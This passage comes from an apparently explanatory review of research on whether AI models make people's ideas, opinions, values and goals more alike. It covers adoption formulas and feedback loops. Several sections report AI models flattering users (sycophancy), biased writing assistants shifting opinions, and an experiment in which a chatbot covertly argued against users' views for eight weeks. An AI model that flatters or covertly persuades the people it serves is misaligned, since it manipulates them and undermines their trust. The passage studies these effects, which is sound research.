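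The comparison also has no group of people working alone, so it can't show whether the AI partner narrowed people's thinking or the human partner widened it. This hardly matters to someone choosing between a colleague and a chatbot, because the result favors the colleague either way. But someone with no colleague available would need to know whether using a chatbot narrows their thinking compared with working alone.

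Another experiment had a similar result for quality. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports that researchers in Germany had 202 university students work with another student, with Google or with ChatGPT. The human pairs did better on one of the main creative tasks. But a high originality score doesn't show that different pairs had different ideas.

### After people stop using the model

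A suggestion might also change how people think after they stop using the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for a week. Each day, the students listed unusual uses for an object and solved a product design problem. On days two to six, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 worked alone. Nobody used it on the first and last days, or a month later, when the students listed uses for a sponge.

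The table shows how similar the students' unusual uses were, as measured with embeddings. The second row averages the five days of use.

| | Worked alone throughout | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the students' creativity returned to normal without ChatGPT but their ideas remained more alike. The difference in similarity was statistically significant at one month, and the students who had used ChatGPT also repeated more of one another's wording. If the effect is real, it is a little under half as large as it was while they were using ChatGPT.

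Several details make this less convincing. A fading habit should have a larger effect after one day than after three weeks, but the difference doubled between day 7 and day 30. On a map of the embeddings, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were as spread out as the others' on day 7 (0.38 and 0.37) and more tightly grouped only on day 30 (0.32 and 0.39). The final comparison used only one object, a sponge, so something particular to sponges could have produced the result. As in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, each person's ideas also appear in many pairs, so the p-value may make the result look more certain than it is.

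The claim that creativity returned to normal has problems too. The paper lists almost equal average novelty scores at one month (2.40 for students who had worked alone and 2.56 for those who had used ChatGPT), but elsewhere it reports a significant difference of 3.69 points in favor of the former ChatGPT users.

Kumar and colleagues tested for a lasting effect with many more people but over a much shorter time. Their 460 participants listed uses for three objects with or without AI help, played the video game Snake for a minute, then listed uses for a new object on their own. In that last task, people who had seen AI ideas were no less original than those who had never had help, and their individual lists were no less varied. The study had only a 70% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it could easily have missed a small one.

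On the unaided task, people who had seen GPT-4o's strategies were less original than people who had never had help. The ideas within each person's list were more alike, and so were the ideas of different people. GPT-4o had based the strategies on SCAMPER, a checklist of moves such as substituting, combining or reversing parts of a thing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that participants hadn't learned the strategies well enough to use them alone, and that applying the same strategies to different objects may have led to similar results.

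This complicates the case for inferential distance. A strategy needs as much interpretation as a card from Eno and Schmidt's deck, yet it narrowed people's lists even while they were using it. Perhaps a general method is easier to carry over to the next task than a finished idea. An idea for a shoe is of little use for a bottle, but "combine it with something else" works for both, so everyone who remembers it starts with the same method. The random choice of cards may also have kept people from settling into one routine.

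The two studies don't necessarily conflict on AI ideas. The students used ChatGPT for ten tasks over five days and could ask it for whatever they wanted, while Kumar and colleagues' participants saw fixed lists for about six minutes in all. Longer, more active use could have a lasting effect that brief exposure doesn't. But the evidence for such an effect comes mainly from a small study with an odd pattern over time, with tentative support from the pooled research that Dolan describes. A stronger test would repeat the five days of use with several hundred people and test them on many different objects a month later.

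## Whether choices, preferences, values and goals converge

Similar texts don't prove that people have similar aims. Two parents can submit the same plan for a book sale, one hoping to pay for a school library and the other to meet the neighbors. People also accept a model's wording for convenience, even when it isn't quite what they think. To find out whether people themselves become more alike, researchers have to measure what they think, pick, want and work toward.

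An opinion is a judgement about a particular matter, such as that the school spends too little on books. A choice is the option a person takes, such as holding a book sale. A preference is a ranking of options, such as a book sale above an auction. A value is a general idea of what matters in life, such as helping others or getting ahead, which a person applies in many situations. A goal is a result someone is trying to bring about, such as raising $2,000 by June.

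Choices, preferences, values and goals can each change while the others stay the same. A parent who prefers auctions may still choose a book sale because the model has already written a plan for one. Two people with the same values may hold opposite opinions because they believe different facts. The heavy AI users who wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness hadn't necessarily become more neutral in their own views.

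### Moving together and moving closer

Convergence means that people's preferences, values or choices become less spread out. Suppose four people rate how much a successful career matters to them, from 0 to 10, before and after talking to a model. Their ratings converge if they are closer together afterwards, but not if they all rise or fall by the same amount.

| | Scores | Average | Average difference between two people |
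|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Common shift | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 3.33 |
| Convergence | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Both | 3.75, 5.25, 6.75, 8.25 | 6 | 2.50 |

Adding one point to every score changes what the group cares about but leaves its members as different as before. In the third row, the average stays at 5 and the spread halves. In the last row, everyone moves a quarter of the way toward a score of 9. This raises the average by one point, as the common shift does, so readers can't distinguish the two if a study reports only averages.

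The ends of a scale can also make a shift shared by everyone look like convergence. If four people scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale that stopped at 8, adding one point to each would give 3, 5, 7 and 8. The spread would shrink, even though the person at the top might care more about a career than the scale could show.

### When an agent makes the choice

Choices could converge most directly if people left them to AI agents, which are programs that act for their users rather than only making suggestions. Columbia Business School gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at the most popular restaurant in the city. If everyone's assistant did this, all the users would eat at the same restaurant, even if they would have picked different ones themselves.

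*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those of a generic agent, which had no information about the person, and a personalized agent, which had a description of them. It measured how distinctive the choices were, meaning how unpopular the chosen items were in general, and how varied each person's own choices were. The second measure is similar to individual range, but it covers the options a person chooses instead of those they consider.

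The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew up to 50 pairs from the pages the user already followed and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. They gave the personalized agent the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's status updates. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random.

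In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogs of 150. Agents running on GPT-5 mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogs. This time, the personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the participant's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows standardized differences from the human comparison. Negative numbers mean the agent's choices were less distinctive or less varied.

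| | Generic agent, Facebook pages | Personalized agent, Facebook pages | Generic agent, catalogs | Personalized agent, catalogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No detectable difference |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Each study defined psychological variety differently. For Facebook, it was how much the personalities of the pages' typical followers varied. For the catalogs, it was the average distance between the embeddings of the chosen items.

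The catalog results show a trade-off between being distinct from other people and varying one's own choices. The generic agent picked much more popular items than people did, but its lists were more varied. The personalized agent picked less popular items, but its lists were psychologically narrower. With Facebook pages, personalization also preserved more distinctiveness but narrowed the range of topics further. Both agents still picked more popular pages than the random comparison.

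Suppose someone picks a crime novel seven times in ten and a history book the other three. An agent that always makes the most likely choice will pick crime every time. Each pick is the best single guess, but the agent never picks history. Another reader's agent might always pick gardening books, so the two readers would still differ from each other, but each would read more narrowly. Matz and colleagues conclude that an agent can capture a person's typical taste and still fail to represent how much that person varies.

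Both losses were larger when an agent picked one item at a time instead of a whole list, and when it was given the person's past choices in the same catalog instead of the summary of their conversations. But agents given those past choices were better at giving unusual lists to people with unusual tastes and varied lists to people with varied tastes. Agents given only the summary were generally no more likely to give an unusual list to someone whose own choices were unusual than to anyone else.

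Distinctiveness is also an indirect measure of whether people's choices overlap. If two agents recommend the same obscure film, both users' lists look distinctive even though they overlap. The score of +0.74 shows that personalized agents chose less popular items, but only comparing the lists with one another would show whether different people received different items. The generic agent's low score is partly a result of the design, since the agent had no information to tell participants apart.

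In both studies, the agents chose on people's behalf. The results show what would happen to choices if people delegated them, but they don't show that anyone's preferences changed. The second study also tested influence on people's own choices by showing participants the catalog in one of three orders: random, chosen by a generic version of ChatGPT, or personalized. Their choices were about equally distinctive and varied in all three groups, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalized orders. So the model's ranking had little effect when people could see all 150 items and choose for themselves. A conversation might have more effect, because the model can give reasons and usually mentions only a few options.

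### Decisions after advice

An AI model that supports whatever each person already thinks might make people's decisions less alike. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy". Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested its effect on 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or how much tax a household owed.

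Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward giving a stranger a little or a lot. They then made some decisions straight away and others after talking with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The model was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

Even so, the two camps moved closer together. After the conversation, people who had leaned toward a high answer gave answers 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people without AI, and those who had leaned toward a low answer gave answers 0.103 higher. The gap therefore shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.028 that separated the camps without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

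The size of the effect depends partly on three decisions with only two possible answers. Anyone who changes their mind on one of these switches to the other group's answer, so even random changes narrow the gap between the groups. Replacing those answers with people's certainty that one option was right for them reduced the overall effect to 0.134.

Agreement with the user did work against convergence. When the researchers told the model to make people feel more confident in their leaning, conversations with it no longer detectably narrowed the gap (0.033). An assistant that tells each person what they want to hear may therefore give people less reason to reconsider and so preserve differences between them, much as a personalized agent can.

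The gap between camps can shrink without any loss of overall variety, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out. Take the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 again, with the first two people in one camp and the last two in the other. The camps average 3 and 7, a gap of four points. If the first camp's scores become 1 and 7 and the second's become 3 and 9, the averages are 4 and 6. The gap has halved, but the four scores are more spread out.

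The experiment's result allows a rough estimate of how overall variety could change. If the two camps are the same size, the variance of all the answers is the variance within the camps plus the square of half the gap between them. Without AI, the total variance is 1 in standardized units, and the gap contributes (1.028/2)², or 0.264. With AI, the gap is 0.812 and contributes 0.165. If people within each camp differed as much as before, the total variance would fall to about 0.90 and the standard deviation by about 5%. If the spread within each camp grew by about 7%, overall variety wouldn't change.

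Some convergence is desirable. If one person overestimates a tax bill and another underestimates it, good advice moves both toward the correct figure. In decisions with a correct answer, the conversations reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing also appeared larger among people who had misunderstood the task at first (0.36, compared with 0.19 for others), although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Both results fit the researchers' explanation that the model told people things they had overlooked.

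That explanation is harder to test for decisions without a correct answer. Someone who planned to give a stranger nothing may decide to give something after hearing a good reason, or may just adopt the amount the model presented as normal. The camps moved together by similar amounts in objective and subjective decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret people's greater certainty after talking to the model as a sign of learning. But certainty rose more with the more sycophantic model, which reduced errors less, so greater certainty is weak evidence of a better decision.

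### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people who haven't asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, depending on the participant.

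The assistant affected what people wrote more than the opinions they later reported. The opinions in their posts moved toward the assistant's side by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterward, the opinions they reported had moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the positive assistant and 0.19 with the negative one, so the posts alone would overstate the change in opinion by more than a factor of two.

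On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any of the assistant's suggestions, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant. Most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias. Even among people who probably disagreed with it, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced or unreasonable.

As with the neutral essays, the effect on variety depends on how opinions were divided at the start. Among people who wrote alone, 35% said social media was good for society, 33% said it wasn't and 32% were undecided. Two people picked at random would give different answers 66.6% of the time, almost the maximum possible with three answers. Among those who wrote with the positive assistant, 45% said it was good. Two of them would differ at most 64.6% of the time, even if the remaining answers split evenly, so variety must have fallen at least slightly.

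If most people had disapproved of social media at first, the same shift toward approval would have made opinions more varied. If half a population used an assistant that praised social media and the other half used one that criticized it, their opinions would move apart. The effect on variety therefore depends as much on the direction of a model's bias and the number of people exposed to it as on the bias's strength.

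In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more divisive topics in two later experiments with 2,582 participants, again giving people suggestions that favored one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Participants' opinions moved almost half a point toward the assistant's side on a five-point scale, and people who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted.

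Reading the same suggestions as fixed text had a weaker effect than seeing them while writing. This suggests that the arguments explain only part of the change, and that working them into one's own text adds to it. People may infer what they think partly from what they have just written. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position". Here, convergence means that the average moved closer to the model's view, which can happen whether or not the spread of views narrows. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. This is plausible if a large population uses one biased model, but the half-point shift the researchers report is a change in the average. To test whether people's views became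 more alike, they would also need to report how much the answers differed from one another.

Both teams deliberately made their assistants one-sided. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's complete sentences took the intended side. Participants also wrote about a topic the researchers chose and answered questions about it soon afterward. An ordinary assistant may have no consistent position on most topics, and most people rarely write essays about public policy.

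Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

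Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion probably had a smaller effect because people heard the arguments less often. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may almost never mention economic policy, so the result is better evidence of how often ordinary use changes opinions than of how well people resist an argument once they hear it.

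The covert chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents of the policy toward each other, because it argued against what each person already believed. If it moved both sides by the same amount, the gap between them narrowed by about 0.07 standard deviations. An assistant that favors one side for everyone would tend to move both groups in the same direction. Studies of persuasion often report both effects as movement in the direction of the argument, although the two affect the range of opinions in a population differently.

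### Values during a difficult decision

People's values usually change over years, but the importance they give to each one can vary with the situation. A conversation about a job offer might make ambition matter more to someone for a while without making them a more ambitious person. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation with a model can have this effect when it isn't meant to persuade.

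The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise other people on three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

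After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how similar each person was to them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their scores to show which values people put first, regardless of how high their ratings were overall. They compared personal focus (being open to change, achieving success and gaining influence) with social focus (security, tradition and concern for others).

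Conversations with each of the three models shifted people's priorities toward personal focus, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with reading the summary. Participants changed mostly by giving more weight to achievement and influence, and their ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the comparison group had almost disappeared.

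This shift was common but temporary. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it reflects the models' tendency toward the values of wealthy Western countries, which other researchers have documented, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so thinking about the dilemma for longer could explain part of the effect.

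To test for convergence, the researchers measured how far each person's priorities were from the average of the others in their condition. They also separated the direction of those priorities (which values a person puts first) from their magnitude (how strongly the person favors those values over the rest). Two people who both put achievement above tradition have similar directions, but their magnitudes differ if one prefers it strongly and the other slightly.

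People's directions did not detectably converge. Immediately after the conversations, when the common shift was largest, their directions had if anything moved slightly apart compared with those of the people who read the summary. The advice they wrote didn't become detectably more alike either, although each person reused words and ideas from their own conversation.

People's magnitudes did converge, but only after the third dilemma. Compared with people who had read the summary, the spread of magnitudes among those who had used a model fell by 39% of its initial size. So people still put different values first but differed less in how strongly they did so. The timing is odd, because the shift toward personal focus had already faded. When direction and magnitude are taken together, about half of the difference in spread came from summary readers becoming more varied. A larger study would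 need to reproduce this before it could count as good evidence of a lasting effect.

The failure to find convergence in direction is also weak evidence that none occurred. With 50 people in each condition, the study was likely to detect a moderate shift in the average, but a change in spread is harder to detect. Right after the conversations, the estimated overall spread had fallen for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.28 scale points. The study could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.33 points, or roughly a quarter of the initial spread.

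Suppose researchers test for convergence by comparing the standard deviations of two separate groups whose scores follow a bell curve. By a rough calculation, 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's standard deviation were about a third smaller. To detect a 10% reduction with the same reliability, they would need about 700 people per group, enough to detect a shift in the average of just 0.15 standard deviations. Measuring the same people several times, as Rahman and colleagues did, can reduce the numbers needed, but an experiment large enough to find a common shift may still be far too small to find convergence.

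People in the comparison group who faced the same dilemma all read the same AI-written summary. Replies from the same model to different people were also very similar, with average similarities of 0.88 to 0.90. Because both groups received similar AI-written material, the experiment can't show whether either way of providing it makes values or advice more alike than thinking without AI does.

### Goals and life plans

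Goals have more lasting consequences than an opinion in a survey or advice on someone else's dilemma. People appear to act on models' advice about their lives. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, cites research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. If a model gave most people the same career advice, their plans could become more alike even if their values stayed different.

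Experiments on goal setting have mostly tested whether AI helps people make and carry out plans. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people set three career goals for the coming month. Some typed in their goals without help, while others first discussed their background, priorities and the activities they found energizing with an AI coach running on Claude Sonnet. About two weeks later, they reported their progress and commitment, and how well the goals matched their interests and values. These measures don't show whether the coach led people to set similar goals, because a goal can match someone's interests even if the coach helped many other people set the same one.

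*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) examined guidance, feedback and suggestions from a chatbot separately. Guidance led people to set more specific goals and make better plans for when and how to act on them. Feedback on their drafts improved both further, but suggestions added no further benefit. This matters for variety because suggesting goals is the most obvious way for a model to give different people the same aim. Guidance and feedback can start from a goal the person already has, so they are closer to AI refinement than to AI ideation.

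Other tools try to widen the range of futures people imagine. *Letters from Future Self* (2025) describes an exercise in which young adults explore careers by exchanging letters with a model playing their older self. The letters might lead people toward different careers, because the model can draw on each person's circumstances, but they might also give many people similar ideas of a successful life. To find out, researchers would have to compare the careers different people considered before and after the exercise.

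The outcomes these studies report don't show whether different people's goals grew more alike, and none of the studies tracks how varied goals are across a population over time. A direct test would record people's goals before they used a model and again months later, with a comparison group that set goals without one. Researchers would also need to check what people did afterward, since someone can type a suggested goal into an app and never act on it.

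Such a test should look for patterns within groups as well as in the whole population. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that models giving career advice emphasized different employment goals when users differed only in a subtle cue about gender. These goals included childcare support, parental leave, flexible hours, company shares and opportunities for promotion. The study did not test how the advice affected people. But if people followed it, women's goals could become more like other women's and men's more like other men's, while the two groups moved apart. The average difference between people across the whole population might then hardly change, despite the convergence within each group.

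## How narrowing grows as more people use the same model

Most of the experiments so far compare a group without AI to a group in which everyone can use it. In an ordinary population, only some people use a model for a given task, and the share who do is the adoption rate. Collective diversity depends on this rate because an idea that a model often suggests becomes a duplicate only when a second person uses it.

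### The adoption formula

Nguyen and colleagues work out the effect of adoption from the average over pairs. Pick two people at random from a large population in which a share x uses the model. The chance that neither of them uses it is (1 − x)², the chance that both do is x², and the chance that exactly one does is 2x(1 − x). Collective diversity is the average dissimilarity over all these pairs, so

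D(x) = (1 − x)²H + x²U + 2x(1 − x)C.

H is the average dissimilarity between what two people produce without AI, U is the average between two AI users, and C is the average between a user and a non-user.

Suppose H is 1, U is 0.6 and C is 0.9. H is a baseline, so the other values can exceed 1. When a quarter of people use the model, diversity is 0.5625 × 1 + 0.0625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.9, or about 0.94. The table also shows the results for a C of 1.1.

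| Adoption rate | Diversity if C = 0.9 | Diversity if C = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With C at 0.9, variety falls by 0.06 when the first quarter of the population adopts the model and by 0.14 when the last quarter does. Pairs in which both people use the model make up 6% of all pairs when a quarter of the population has adopted it, and 56% when three quarters have. A company that sees little change in the variety of ideas when a few staff try a model could therefore still lose a lot of variety when everyone has it.

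With C at 1.1, a little adoption raises diversity. This can happen when the model's most frequent suggestions differ from the ideas people usually have. If most parents think of a cake sale and the model usually suggests a sponsored read, the first few users add something new. Diversity peaks at about 1.02 when a sixth of the population uses the model, returns to its starting level at a third, and falls to the same 0.6 when everyone uses it.

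Rearranging the formula shows what decides the early effect:

D(x) = H + 2(C − H)x + (H + U − 2C)x².

When x is small, x² is tiny, so the first adopters raise diversity whenever C is greater than H, no matter how alike the users are. AI ideas may have added variety in this way in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, where people's own ideas were converging. With the similarity measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, C is at least the average of H and U, so the x² term is never positive. The loss of diversity at adoption level x is then at most x times the loss at full adoption.

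### What happened when people shared the work with a model

Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities for two kinds of writing. In one, people proposed a creative scientific hypothesis, for example to explain why stars were disappearing one by one. In the other, they wrote a story of three to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Each kind had four tasks. The researchers collected about 50 answers per task in each of 11 settings, from 450 participants for the hypotheses and 1,800 for the stories.

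The settings differed in how people and the model divided the work. Some people worked alone. Others edited a draft by the model, gave the model a draft to finish, gave it ideas to write up, or wrote up its ideas themselves. The researchers used the model's answers directly to represent people who copy them. The basic version of each setting used one model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers simulated a given adoption rate by mixing answers from people with and without AI.

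As more people used the model, the average quality of answers generally rose and their diversity generally fell. Copying the model's answers raised quality the most, saved the most time and reduced diversity the most. Diversity did not follow this pattern when the model supplied ideas and people wrote the answers. At full adoption, hypotheses produced this way were more diverse than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less diverse. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the answers.

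This seems to contradict the metaphor experiment, in which diversity fell when AI generated ideas but not when it refined people's own. Two differences between the settings could explain the discrepancy. The model's ideas were phrases of three to five words, which left people a lot to work out, like the cards in the study by Anderson and colleagues. And when the model finished a person's draft, it was told to edit or adapt the hypothesis freely and to be as creative as possible, which invites much bigger changes than polishing a sentence does.

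Nguyen and colleagues conclude that finer-grained interaction helps preserve diversity. In their two finer-grained settings, people could ask for new ideas, or revise their own ideas and ask for a new draft. But diversity held up well in only one setting, so who wrote the final answer may matter more than the number of exchanges. A follow-up experiment supports this, because diversity still rose when people received the model's ideas only once.

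That follow-up also tested whether the simulated adoption rates were realistic. About 50 people in each of three conditions could accept or decline help from GPT-5.4 with the hypothesis tasks. In the table, 1 is the result for people without AI.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Diversity expected from mixing | Rated quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
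| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The simulated populations predicted diversity well, even though people chose whether to use AI. The simulations overestimated quality by 0.07 to 0.10, perhaps because the people who accepted AI help differed from those who declined it.

The researchers checked their embedding score against human judgment by asking three annotators to group answers that expressed the same hypothesis. The annotators found an average of 7.5 distinct hypotheses among 20 answers by people working alone, 1.8 among 20 answers copied from GPT-5.4, and 7.7 among answers that people wrote from its ideas. The answers written from its ideas therefore varied in substance as well as wording. The embedding score for copied answers was 0.33, far below the 0.84 in the table for half adoption. The two scores come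 from different sets of tasks, but they fit the formula's pattern, in which the loss of variety speeds up as adoption rises.

Across the ten sets of answers, the embedding score and the annotators' counts correlated at 0.98. The very low scores for copying probably account for much of that correlation. The annotators also didn't group answers that the model had written from people's ideas or drafts, so the loss of diversity in those settings could partly reflect more similar wording.

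Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the single model with a mixture of five, each answering as a randomly chosen persona, such as a fan of crime novels in Washington, D.C. When everyone copied the models' answers, diversity was 0.44 higher for hypotheses and 0.46 higher for stories than when people worked alone. More than half of each gain came from the personas. The mixture added 0.13 to 0.18 when the models finished people's drafts or wrote up their ideas, but it made little difference when people wrote the answer from the models' ideas (−0.02 for hypotheses and 0.08 for stories).

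The loss of diversity depends on how much the model shapes each answer as well as on how many people use it. Nguyen and colleagues treat answers written with AI as a mixture, in which a share λ resembles the model's own answers and the rest resemble people's. The share of model-like answers in the whole population is then λ times x, the share of people who use the model. By this reasoning, a population in which everyone's answers are half model-like loses as much diversity as one in which half the people copy the model and the rest ignore it. When the researchers predicted diversity in settings they had set aside for testing, a formula that included the model's influence and answers had an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.031 for one based on the adoption rate alone.

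### Who gains and who bears the cost

A person who uses the model gets most of the benefit and bears almost none of the loss in diversity. The simulated populations suggest that raters in the follow-up experiment scored GPT-5.4's own answers about 60% higher than unaided ones. In the invented example with C at 0.9, when half of a population of 1,000 already uses the model, one more user lowers the group's diversity by only about 0.0004. Oliver Hauser, quoted in University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, compares the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does what suits them and the group ends up worse off.

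Copying finished answers narrows the range of ideas most, and people also have the strongest incentive to do it, because it brought the best ratings for the least time. Yet half of the people who could copy a finished answer declined, and more people accepted ideas than answers. With about 50 people per condition, the difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but it suggests that people also care about doing the work themselves.

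*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes the dilemma as a game between writers. Each writer chooses how far to move from their preferred style toward the model's. Moving brings a reward for sounding clear and polished (b) and a penalty for sounding less like oneself (c). Writers also value being different from one another (θ). If b, c and θ are the same for all writers and b is greater than 2θ, each writer moves a fraction (b − θ)/(b − θ + c) of the way. The best fraction for the group is smaller, (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c).

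Suppose b is 3 and both c and θ are 1. Each writer moves two-thirds of the way to the model's style, although the group would do best if everyone moved halfway. Because the paper's diversity measure squares distances, keeping a third of the original distance leaves a ninth of the original diversity, while keeping half would leave a quarter. Writers conform more than is best for the group because a distinctive style also makes everyone else's style stand out more, and no one is rewarded for that. Writers who refuse to conform lose too, because the others are all closer to the same norm.

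These results depend on θ, which measures how much people value difference. If θ is 0, the writers' choices are also best for the group, and the model's style is just a useful standard. The paper gives no estimate of θ for real writers. The formulas also assume that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's.

Competition can reward individuals for being different. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) uses the word game Scattergories as an example. Players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter, and score only if no one else gives the same answer. For a fish beginning with S, "snapper" may be a better choice than "salmon". Raghavan proves that stronger competition of this kind increases diversity, but still leaves less than would be best for the group.

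A small invented example shows the reason. Two schools in one town each need to raise money. A book sale would bring in $3,000 and an auction $2,000, and schools that hold the same event split the money. A school with no rival would always hold the book sale. With a rival, neither school can gain by changing its plan if both choose the book sale 80% of the time. Each then raises $1,800 on average, or $3,600 together. If both chose it 60% of the time, they would raise $3,800 together. They choose the book sale too often because each school counts money won from the other as a gain, although it adds nothing to the town's total.

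When Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, the best model depended on how strong the competition was. A model that gives slightly worse but less common answers can win when many players use the leading one. This gives people a reason to switch models and developers a reason to build different ones. How much switching helps depends on the task. In Scattergories, changing the model could greatly change which answers were likely, while rewording the prompt barely did. But on Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, using models from different companies added little variety.

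Competition also discourages duplicates only where they hurt the people who produce them. A parent planning a school book sale loses nothing if a school in another city holds the same one. And people can't avoid a duplicate they don't know about, as with the nine toys called "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

### Feedback over time

The adoption formula assumes that people who don't use the model are unaffected by those who do. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often were spreading faster in podcasts, where people were speaking and not pasting text. If non-users also pick up the model's habits, H and C can fall as adoption rises, and the formula will understate the loss.

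Language models can change too. Morteza Dehghani, quoted by USC Dornsife, describes a loop in which a model's output becomes part of shared knowledge and then part of the next model's training data. Thejaswi and colleagues built a mathematical model of such a loop. In it, each writer has a fixed preferred style and, at every step, moves toward a blend of that style and the language model's current style. The weight given to the language model's style is called conformity.

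Suppose Ana likes to write 20% of her sentences in the first person and Ben likes to write 60%. They share a language model that starts at 30%, and both have a conformity of one half. The table shows where they will end up according to the paper's formulas.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred style | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| Shared model that never changes | 25% | 45% | 20 |
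| Shared model retrained on both writers | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Personalized models, two-thirds of new data from the user | 25% | 55% | 30 |
| Personalized models, all new data from the user | 20% | 60% | 40 |

A shared model halves the gap between the two writers whether or not it learns from them. Retraining moves the model to their average of 40%, so both write more in the first person than they would with the fixed model, but the gap between them is the same. A personalized model preserves more of the gap because it moves toward its user's preference. In the last row, Ana's model ends up writing exactly as she prefers, so conforming to it doesn't change how she writes.

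Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten features of style over 200 steps. Diversity ended at about 0.057 when each writer's model learned only from the whole population, and at 0.171, three times as high, when each model learned only from its own user. They chose the settings to compare the mechanisms and did not fit them to data, so the numbers aren't forecasts.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each person's preferred style is fixed. Those styles pull Ana and Ben apart at every step, however long they use the model. If people came to prefer whatever they had recently written, that pull would weaken. The paper also covers the extreme case, where diversity decays to zero because people have no preferences of their own and all move toward the same target.

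The mild effect of retraining has a similar explanation. In the mathematical model, a retrained system exactly reproduces the average of its users' styles. Real training often makes common answers more common, so each round could narrow the range a little further. The mild effect also depends on all writers conforming to the same degree. When conformity varied between writers in the simulations, the retrained shared model ended with less diversity than the fixed one.

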